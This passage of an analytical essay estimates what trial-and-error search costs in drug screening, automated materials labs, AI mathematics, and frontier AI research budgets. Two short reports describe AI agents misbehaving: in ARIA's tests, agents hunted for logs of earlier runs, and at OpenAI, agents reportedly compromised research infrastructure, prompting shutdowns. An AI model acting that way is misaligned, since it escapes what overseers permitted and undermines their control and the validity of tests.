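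Stokes and colleagues got a smaller improvement in 2020 with a neural network trained on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. About 5 percent of those molecules had stopped its growth. The network ranked some 6,000 other compounds, and the team tested 99 from the top of the list and 63 from the bottom. Of the top 99, 51 worked, a tenfold gain over the hit rate in the training set, compared with 2 of the bottom 63. Ranking can multiply a hit rate of $p$ by at most $1/p$, so the largest possible gain was about 20-fold here, compared with 4,700-fold where one compound in 4,700 worked.

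### When better ranking saves money

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, built an economic model of this kind of search. A predictive model, which could be a chemist's intuition or an AI system, gives every design a probability of success. Each test costs the same amount $c$, and the first success ends the search and earns a payoff of 1. The best policy is to rank the designs by probability and test from the top until one succeeds or the next design's probability falls below $c$. If the design at rank $z$ succeeds with probability $q_z$ and the search goes no further than rank $z^*$, the chance of success $F$ and the expected number of tests $D$ are

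$$F = 1 - \prod_{z=1}^{z^*}(1-q_z) \approx 1 - e^{-\sum q_z}, \qquad D = \sum_{z=1}^{z^*}\ \prod_{j<z}(1-q_j).$$

The expected profit is $F - cD$. When all the probabilities are equal, $F$ reduces to the formula for undirected search.

Suppose a company has 10,000 compounds, each with a 0.1 percent chance of working as far as anyone can tell, and a success is worth the price of 500 tests. Each test then returns half its price on average, so testing is not worthwhile. Now suppose a predictive model raises the chance to 2 percent for its top 100 compounds and lowers it slightly for the rest. If the company tests only those 100 and stops at the first success, it succeeds 87 percent of the time, runs 43 tests on average, and expects a profit worth 390 tests. A better model that raised the chance to 5 percent would cut the average to 20 tests, but the expected profit would rise only to 477, because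 the first model already provides most of the 500 that a success is worth.

Better predictions can make more designs worth testing, or they can rule out so many that the search gets shorter. If two designs have the same expected value, the searcher should first test the one that is less likely to work but more valuable if it does, because success there ends the search with a more valuable result.

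Testing capacity still limits a laboratory that wants a steady supply of successes, because its output is the number of tests it can run times the hit rate. After docking raised the hit rate to 35 percent, even a perfect ranking could not have tripled the number of hits from the same number of tests. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing.

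The best way to schedule tests also depends on how long each one takes. In the example with the 2 percent model, the company could test all 100 compounds at once in the time of a single test. Testing them in sequence would use 43 tests on average but take 43 times as long. Large batches therefore suit slow tests, such as clinical trials. Fast tests are better run one at a time, and a laboratory that does so also gains more from any further increase in speed. Agrawal and colleagues think a field can get stuck running slow tests in large batches, because it gets the full benefit of better predictions only after reorganizing its laboratories.

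### The A-Lab dispute

At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, heat them, and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then identifies the product and decides what to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), as later corrected, reports that the laboratory made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. It tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day and about ten for each compound it made, and 30 percent of them produced their target.

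A model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes per target, and these recipes produced 30 of the 36 successes. When the recipes for a target failed, another algorithm used the observed reactions and calculated energies to choose new ingredients. It improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had produced nothing with the first recipes. It also skipped recipes that would pass through a mixture it had already seen, which could cut the candidates for a target by up to 80 percent.

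Seventeen of the A-Lab's targets failed, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. The researchers reground some of those samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more compounds. The A-Lab's software could not have done this itself because its designers had not included these steps among its options.

The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71 percent, as Chemistry World reported. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, different elements often share positions at random, and Leeman and colleagues thought two thirds of the claimed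 successes were probably known compounds of this disordered kind. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable. A measured pattern that matches the target well may match a known material, or a mixture of several, equally well.

*Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, settled part of the dispute. A manual re-analysis, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The researchers removed one more compound because it had been in the training data, and said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the two sides also disagree about what the laboratory was supposed to make.

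The search cost depends heavily on what counts as a success. The 353 recipes work out to about 9 per success by the original count and about 10 by the corrected one. If the aim was materials new to science and Leeman and colleagues are right, the laboratory had no successes, so the data give no upper limit on the number of recipes per discovery.

### How far self-driving laboratories beat random search

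The A-Lab study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many experiments the software saved. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected studies that had one. They define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. Across 42 studies with 63 comparisons, the median was 6. At that median, a search that takes 59 random trials would take about ten.

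Software that chose which experiments to run tended to beat random sampling by a larger factor when an experiment had more variables to set. In one study of 2,121 catalysts that varied in six dimensions, the software needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random sampling. In a simulated search for better palladium films, 100 guided steps did as well as 10,000 random ones.

The advantage over random search, measured by the best result after equal numbers of experiments, peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. It presumably shrinks after that because random search eventually finds good settings too.

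Most of these comparisons replay old data instead of running new experiments, and the most common baseline is random sampling, which is easier to beat than a skilled chemist would be. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40 percent measured performance against any reference. Teams with disappointing comparisons may have been less likely to publish them. For these reasons, I would treat 6 as an optimistic figure for the saving over ordinary laboratory practice.

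### ARIA's invented worlds

Self-driving laboratories usually adjust settings toward a known goal, but the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether language models could discover rules that nobody had written down. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system in which language-model agents propose hypotheses, choose one, run the experiment and study the result. ARIA placed Albert in five simulated worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth, and Albert had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours.

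Scores rose sharply across models released over about six months, but varied a lot by subject. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the world of cause and effect, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

These scores are generous because ARIA kept each model's best of three runs per world and did not penalize wrong rules. A model with a 40 percent chance of finding each of five rules would average two rules per run, but its best of three runs would average 2.9. ARIA also did not track cost, so its results do not show the cost of finding each rule.

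Unlike the first test, the second lowered Albert's score for each experiment it ran. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material. ARIA tried letting it write its own optimization programs, letting it keep notes on good strategies between runs, and both together. Over 50 runs of each version, these additions helped surprisingly little, and the programs sometimes led to long debugging sessions. In early runs, agents had looked for the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from each other.

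### What a solved Erdős problem costs

In mathematics, almost all the compute goes into proposing candidates rather than checking them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve searched for objects and programs that a computer could score directly. Many other problems require a proof, which a computer can check if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, used Lean to measure the cost of such a search. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that Bloom chose as important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

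*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, based on 68 attempts at $300 each, or about $20,000 for two solutions. The actual spending was higher because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software used those of an older model. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572, which puts the cost of the run at about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, to problem 1, which did not count because it had cost $405. Including it, each solution cost about $12,000.

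Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varied setups. In total, it spent over $220,000 and Astra had solved five problems, an average of about $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
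| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2 percent of the money spent, and nearly all the rest went on failures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not" because counting only the successes would put the price at a few hundred dollars per solution.

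### Why the price does not carry over

The hit rate varies so much between problems that neither $10,000 nor $44,000 is a good forecast of the cost of the next one. In the official run the hit rate was 3 percent. If every attempt had a 3 percent chance of success, 172 attempts would all fail only about once in 170 times. Yet Astra failed in all 172 attempts on 56 problems, while it solved problems 74 and 126 every time. The formula for undirected search does not apply to repeated attempts on one problem. Repeated attempts help when Astra has a moderate chance of success, as with problem 548, and may be useless when it lacks an idea that the proof needs.

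The amount of search needed per solution also depends on who chose the problems. Another team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and variants, chosen because somebody had already written them in Lean. It settled nine, a seemingly similar rate of 2.5 percent. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements came from only seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved just four of those. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods.

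Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, another Erdős question, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used. A model could find a correct argument, but the budget could run out before the model had written it in Lean.

These figures go out of date quickly. The web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclosed little about how they got their best results, including how much compute they used. The number of solved problems can therefore rise quickly without the public learning how much compute each solution took.

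### The price and reliability of a check

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model. Adamczewski and Bloom also used a separate program to confirm that a submission proved the exact statement, without new assumptions or altered definitions. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI announced ten Lean-checked results in August.

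Checking proofs written in ordinary language takes much more labor. First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, used thirty expert referees to check 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. The organizers would have to repeat that work for every new AI system.

The reliability of a check matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a share $p$ of candidates are good, the check accepts a good one with probability $s$, and it wrongly accepts a bad one with probability $\alpha$. The share of accepted candidates that are really good is

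$$\frac{ps}{ps + \alpha(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent, $s$ at 80 percent and $\alpha$ at 5 percent, 14 percent of positive results are real, so there are about six false discoveries for every real one. At a hit rate of 30 percent, 87 percent of positive results from the same check would be real. A laboratory that tried a million compounds with the A-Lab's original X-ray analysis would probably report mostly false discoveries.

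| Field | What checks a candidate | Price of a check | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Lean | Very little compute | The formal statement differs from the question |
| Drug screening | A test on a protein or cell | A robot's time and a little of the compound | A hit turns out to be useless as a drug |
| New materials | Synthesis and X-ray measurement | Hours in a furnace | A known material fits the same pattern |
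| AI research with a score | A training run | About 0.1 to 100 GPU-hours for small models | Luck, or a gain that disappears in larger models |
| Open questions in AI research | Experiments and expert reviewers | GPU-hours and skilled people's time | Weak tests and disputed judgments |

Most of the AI searches in the previous two sections belong in the fourth row. Their scores are automatic, like Lean's proof checks, but noisy, so researchers need repeat runs. Prime Intellect required eight runs for each speedrun record, which reduces $\alpha$ but takes eight times the compute. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents belong in the last row, where more proposals help little without better ways to judge them.

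The compute needed to check a result in AI research also depends on the scale at which the result must hold. No equivalent of Lean can certify from a one-hour run that a method will work at a thousand times the scale, so a laboratory has to train a larger model to find out.

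## What trials cost at frontier AI laboratories, and how many they can run

Large confirming runs are expensive, and the leading laboratories rarely say how many they do. Outsiders can look at research papers, which describe the experiments behind individual ideas, and company accounts, which show total spending on computing power.

### Thirty-six ideas in two open models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025) lists 36 ideas used in pretraining two language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies had published unusually full accounts of how they built these models. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each idea, Barnett added up the compute used for every model the researchers trained for the original paper. He also recorded the combined peak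 speed of the chips they used. The table converts some of his totals at $10^{18}$ FLOP per GPU-hour.

| Idea | Year | What it does | GPU-hours in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts the parameters during training | 18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Provides the basic design of current language models | 40 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Encodes each token's place in the text | 96 |
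| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up attention by moving less data | 620 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and training text | 105,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Saves memory when the model runs | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | Uses only part of the model for each token | 119,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 385,000 |

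Nine of the 36 ideas needed almost no FLOP. Nearly all of these reorganize a calculation without changing its result, so testing them doesn't require training a model to check that it still learns as well. Most of them split training across many chips, and a test takes a few training steps on a large cluster. Researchers testing one such method in 2021 used chips with the combined peak speed of about 485 H100s, so an hour on that cluster is equivalent to about 485 H100-hours.

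For the other 27 ideas, the compute per paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The compute that chips provided per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median idea of this kind will take $10^{24}$ FLOP, or a million GPU-hours, by 2028. That is a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

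Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, studied how a limit on compute would affect this kind of research. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, would still have allowed about half of the 36 ideas, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably would not slow it in rival countries either.

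Older ideas account for much of that half. All eight ideas from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, some more than 50 times as much. The result for eight H100s is also weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and 12 of the 15 ideas that used the most compute lack one, so the sample leans toward small projects.

### Published compute and necessary compute

The published experiments behind all 36 ideas add up to about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. They would cost about $3 million today at $2 per GPU-hour, a typical rental price for an H100.

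The researchers certainly used more, because the total, like the speedrun's list of records, leaves out most failures and the earlier work behind each success. It also leaves out the larger runs in which other teams often checked an idea. If only 6 percent of attempts succeed, as in ASI-Evolve's search for attention designs, and a failure takes as much compute as a success, the total rises about 17-fold, to $50 million.

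Yet the published figures do not measure the minimum compute needed. Researchers with plenty of chips run more comparisons and train bigger models than their decisions require. Barnett expects that under a cap on compute they would use smaller models, stop unpromising runs sooner, and turn to ideas that take less compute to test.

The transformer shows how large this slack can be. Its inventors used about 40 GPU-hours. A later comparison found that a transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP, which takes one H100 a few seconds, matched an older kind of network trained with eight times as much compute. The later researchers had years of advice on how to set up a transformer, which the inventors did not. But someone who already had the right design could have seen its value with far less than 40 GPU-hours.

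### Gains that grow with scale

That comparison comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 5 if a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a fifth of the compute.

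First they ran ablations, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with its predecessor and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the switch from the older network to the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the gain measured with all the changes together was only 7.9.

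Some improvements were hard to test this way, so the researchers took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, up to 3 for better training text, and about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these raised the total to a factor of about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the figure of 22,000.

They then looked for improvements that are worth more at larger scale. The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before 2017. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

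$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L$ is the validation loss and $C$ the training compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is therefore proportional to

$$C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{0.39},$$

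where $C$ is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments it rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one.

An early-style transformer without the later components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. By the same formula, the combined advantage of those components grows by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

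Extending the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, dividing compute better between model size and training text for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. The first two make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. Another factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

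These totals are very uncertain, because the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below 2023 budgets. Making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the curves matched to the data at $10^{16}$ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might also narrow their gap with the transformer. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, or about 72 H100-hours, and would be worth repeating with a thousand times as much compute. The direction of the result seems more secure, since the transformer's lead grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

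Measured progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with a growing budget, their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice that of ordinary transformers.

Barnett counted every idea on his list equally, but given these results, two of them, the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, may account for most of the gain. The experiments behind the transformer paper took about 40 GPU-hours, well within his cap, while those behind the Chinchilla paper took 105,000, far beyond it. A cap would also have reduced the benefit from the transformer, because its advantage is smaller in small models.

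### From small tests to large runs

Laboratories avoid much of the expense of full-size trials by screening ideas in a series of smaller trials that increase in size. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry often call the experiments that prepare for a final training run "derisking runs".

The amount of compute rises steeply along this ladder. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with $N$ parameters needs

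$$6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2 \text{ FLOP},$$

so ten times as many parameters take a hundred times the compute. The table shows a made-up ladder on this basis.

| Parameters | GPU-hours per run | Candidates tested | GPU-hours for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 billion | 120 | 300 | 36,000 |
| 10 billion | 12,000 | 10 | 120,000 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million |

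The whole ladder takes about 1.4 million GPU-hours, which costs $2.7 million at $2 an hour. The last run uses 88 percent of that compute, although it is only one of more than 10,000 trials. Training all 10,000 candidates at 100 billion parameters would cost $24 billion.

A laboratory can spread the compute for that run over several surviving ideas by testing them together. But gains from separate ideas often overlap, as the ablations showed, so researchers have to test the combination. If it does worse than they hoped, they may not know which idea is responsible.

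Early stopping saves compute within a stage. Suppose 64 candidates start training. After one sixty-fourth of a full run, the researchers stop the worse half, let the others train to twice that length, and repeat until one candidate finishes. The first round uses as much compute as one full run, and each of the six later rounds uses half as much, for a total of four full runs instead of 64. But this method favors candidates that learn quickly at first. Large models, for instance, usually trail small ones early in training and overtake them later, so researchers have to compare models of the same size or give slow starters more time.

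The best settings also change with network size. Gundlach and colleagues trained each type of network at 11 sizes with eight learning rates, using 5 percent of the recommended amount of text each time. At each size, they fitted a curve to the eight final losses and chose the learning rate at its lowest point. They then fitted a second curve relating the best rate to the number of parameters and used it to set the rate for every full run. The eight short runs at each size used 40 percent as much compute in total as one run of the recommended length.

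Another approach makes the best settings depend less on model size. Greg Yang and colleagues developed maximal update parametrization, which rescales a network's starting parameters and learning rates as it gets wider. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. Such rules help with tuning, but researchers cannot use them to determine whether a new idea will still be useful in the larger model.

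### How a small test can rank ideas wrongly

A proxy can be useful even if its rankings are fairly inaccurate. Suppose the quality of ideas at full scale follows a bell curve and has a correlation $\rho$ with proxy scores. If a laboratory picks the best of $n$ candidates by proxy score, the chosen idea's true quality is on average $\rho E_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If a proxy trial takes a hundredth of the compute of a full trial, the laboratory can run 1,000 proxy trials instead of ten full ones. The chosen idea would then average $3.24\rho$ standard deviations above the mean with proxy trials and 1.54 with full trials, so proxy trials are better if the correlation is above about 0.47.

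The correlation may well be higher than that for ordinary improvements to the transformer, since their combined value hardly changed with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. It is likely to be lower for ideas whose value depends on scale. Suppose an idea needs 10 percent more compute than the standard recipe in a one-GPU-hour test, but its relative efficiency then improves with scale as fast as the transformer's did against the LSTM. A laboratory that screened at one GPU-hour would reject the idea, even though the standard recipe would need 13 times as much compute as the idea at 1,000 GPU-hours.

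Small tests have misled the field in this way before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more training text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate. Later research traced the difference to three features of the 2020 experiments. The models were small, the researchers left some parameters out of their count, and they raised the learning rate over the same number of steps at the start of every run.

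Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how many times as much compute the older rule needs to reach the same loss, if the Chinchilla results are right. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, about ten GPU-hours, the ratio is 1.0, so an experiment of that size could not have told the two rules apart. The ratio is 1.8 at $10^{21}$ FLOP and about 7 at $10^{23}$ FLOP, the scale of the Chinchilla experiments. A laboratory would therefore have needed a good deal of compute to discover that the older rule was wasteful, though nobody knows how many developers followed it.

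Unsuitable settings can also make a comparison misleading. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with a 2017 recipe, its loss was 6.5. Without dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, the loss fell to 5.9. Dropout helps when a model sees the same text many times, but they had enough text to avoid that repetition. A 2025 study found only a small gap between Adam and the older optimizer SGD for training transformers with the right settings. Researchers had thought for years that SGD was much worse. A researcher who ran a single quick test of SGD would probably have rejected it.

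An automated search that relied on small models would make these mistakes faster. Testing each idea at two or three model sizes would help by showing whether the gain grows with size, but the extra runs would leave less compute for testing other ideas.

### What OpenAI's 2024 budget could buy

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 from investor documents that reporters had seen. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also reported $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of an expense spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the full $2 billion, which together with training makes $5 billion for research and development. If OpenAI had spread the expense over three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last months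 of the year are projections.

Final training runs, the ones that produce the released models, accounted for 9.6 percent of the $5 billion, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest, for GPT-4.5, from the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) and the length of the run (90 to 165 days).

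That leaves about $4.5 billion, or 2.25 billion GPU-hours at $2 each. If OpenAI had used all of it for trials of a single size, it could have run the following number at each size.

| Size of each trial | GPU-hours | Price of one trial | Trials for $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for a week | 1,344 | $2,700 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 chips for two weeks | 336,000 | $670,000 | 6,700 |
| 10,000 chips for a month | 7.2 million | $14 million | 310 |

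The smallest of these trials uses about two thirds as much compute as training GPT-2 did. The medium one uses nearly as much as all the work in the multi-token prediction paper, the biggest project on Barnett's list. A laboratory would run a mix of sizes. If it split its money equally among the three, it could run about 560,000 small trials, 2,200 medium ones and 100 large ones. The price of an H100-hour ranged from about $1.50 to $3, so each count could be a third lower or a third higher.

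The real number of trials must have been smaller, because the $4.5 billion also paid for other things, such as generating artificial training text and training models that OpenAI never released. Research jobs also crash, wait for other jobs or leave chips idle while somebody looks for a bug, so a dollar of research spending buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. Researchers also repeat runs to reduce noise. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual proportions, but if half of the money went to trials and each candidate took two runs on average, the numbers in the table would fall to a quarter: 420,000 small trials, 1,700 medium ones or 80 large ones.

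Even so, OpenAI spent about 1,500 times as much in one year outside its final runs as the published experiments behind all 36 ideas Barnett examined would cost. The difference probably comes partly from failed attempts, secret ideas, large confirming runs and work on the later stages of training, which Barnett left out.

Two smaller Chinese companies provide a check, because both published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million over the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimated the compute used for each company's released models, converted it to dollars, and compared the result with this spending. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, since developers pay for a model before it comes out.

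Final runs took 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's accounts leave out the hardware it owns.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The estimates suggest that laboratories of any size spend most of their research computing on work other than their released models.

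### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's filing for a stock market listing that it spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The 2026 figure was two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill. It includes Claude's work for the company's staff, so it covers both the experiments and the inference used to propose and code them.

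According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

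OpenAI's chip count gives a rough test of the $2 price. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If that number had tripled over the year, the average was about a million, which comes to about 9 billion GPU-hours for the year. OpenAI spent about $17 billion in 2025, or about $1.90 per GPU-hour.

For 2026, the table assumes that OpenAI spends two thirds of its $50 billion on research and development, the same share as Anthropic in the first half of the year. It also assumes that both companies spend a tenth of their research and development money on final runs. Each column again assumes that all the money goes to trials of one size.

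| Company and period | Spending outside final runs | 8 chips for a week | 1,000 chips for two weeks | 10,000 chips for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $109 million | 41,000 | 160 | 8 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $189 million | 70,000 | 280 | 13 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.5 billion | 1.7 million | 6,700 | 310 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.3 billion | 2.0 million | 7,900 | 370 |
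| OpenAI, 2026, rough projection | $30 billion | 11 million | 45,000 | 2,100 |

The last two rows are the least certain. Nobody has published the share of final runs at either company for 2026, and Anthropic uses several kinds of chip at prices it does not disclose. Both companies also have to divide their computing between research and customers. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, and it says in its filing that customers want more than it can supply.

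The number of trials grows more slowly than the budget if trials keep getting larger. If spending triples each year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, a laboratory has 3.9 times as many FLOP each year. If its trials also grow 2.53 times larger each year, like the ones in Barnett's list, it can run only about 1.5 times as many. With Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending, the number of trials would about double each year. A laboratory could keep more of its trials small, but it would then depend more on proxies.

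### Experiments and agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in its research organization rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI did not state how many experiments that was or how large they were.

The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company thinks its agents are speeding up research. It also says its available compute grew greatly over the same period. If compute per researcher tripled, researchers could have run three times as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents, provided they had time to set them up. Separating the two causes would require data on compute per experimenter and the average size of an experiment. How far agents' labor can make up for a shortage of chips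 depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips.

Security measures further complicate the August record. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and then restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it restricted its new model Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

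Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run on the freed chips. If these were smaller than the Astra experiments they replaced, the change would have raised the number of experiments per person without speeding up research.

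Inference by agents is also becoming a significant expense. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. On OpenAI's chart, Willison (2026) read earlier values of almost nothing in February and about $150 a day in June. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labor, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents spent very few tokens on high-level planning.

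These sums are small next to the cost of trials, at least for now. If OpenAI's research organization has 2,000 members and each uses $600 of inference a day, the total would be about $440 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the $30 billion projected above. At $7,000 a day each, it would be $5.1 billion, or 17 percent. The actual cost to OpenAI is probably much lower, since customers' prices include a profit. Anthropic, for comparison, spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

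The growth rate of spending on coding agents matters more than its current level. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings would raise the median researcher's spending from $600 to $38,000 a day. At that rate, 2,000 people would use $28 billion a year at the prices customers pay, nearly the whole projected budget for trials. Even if OpenAI's own cost were only 15 percent of those prices, inference would take more than $4 billion of computing a year away from experiments. Spending can't double every month for long. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit on research as agents remove other obstacles.

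## Forecasting AGI by counting past trials

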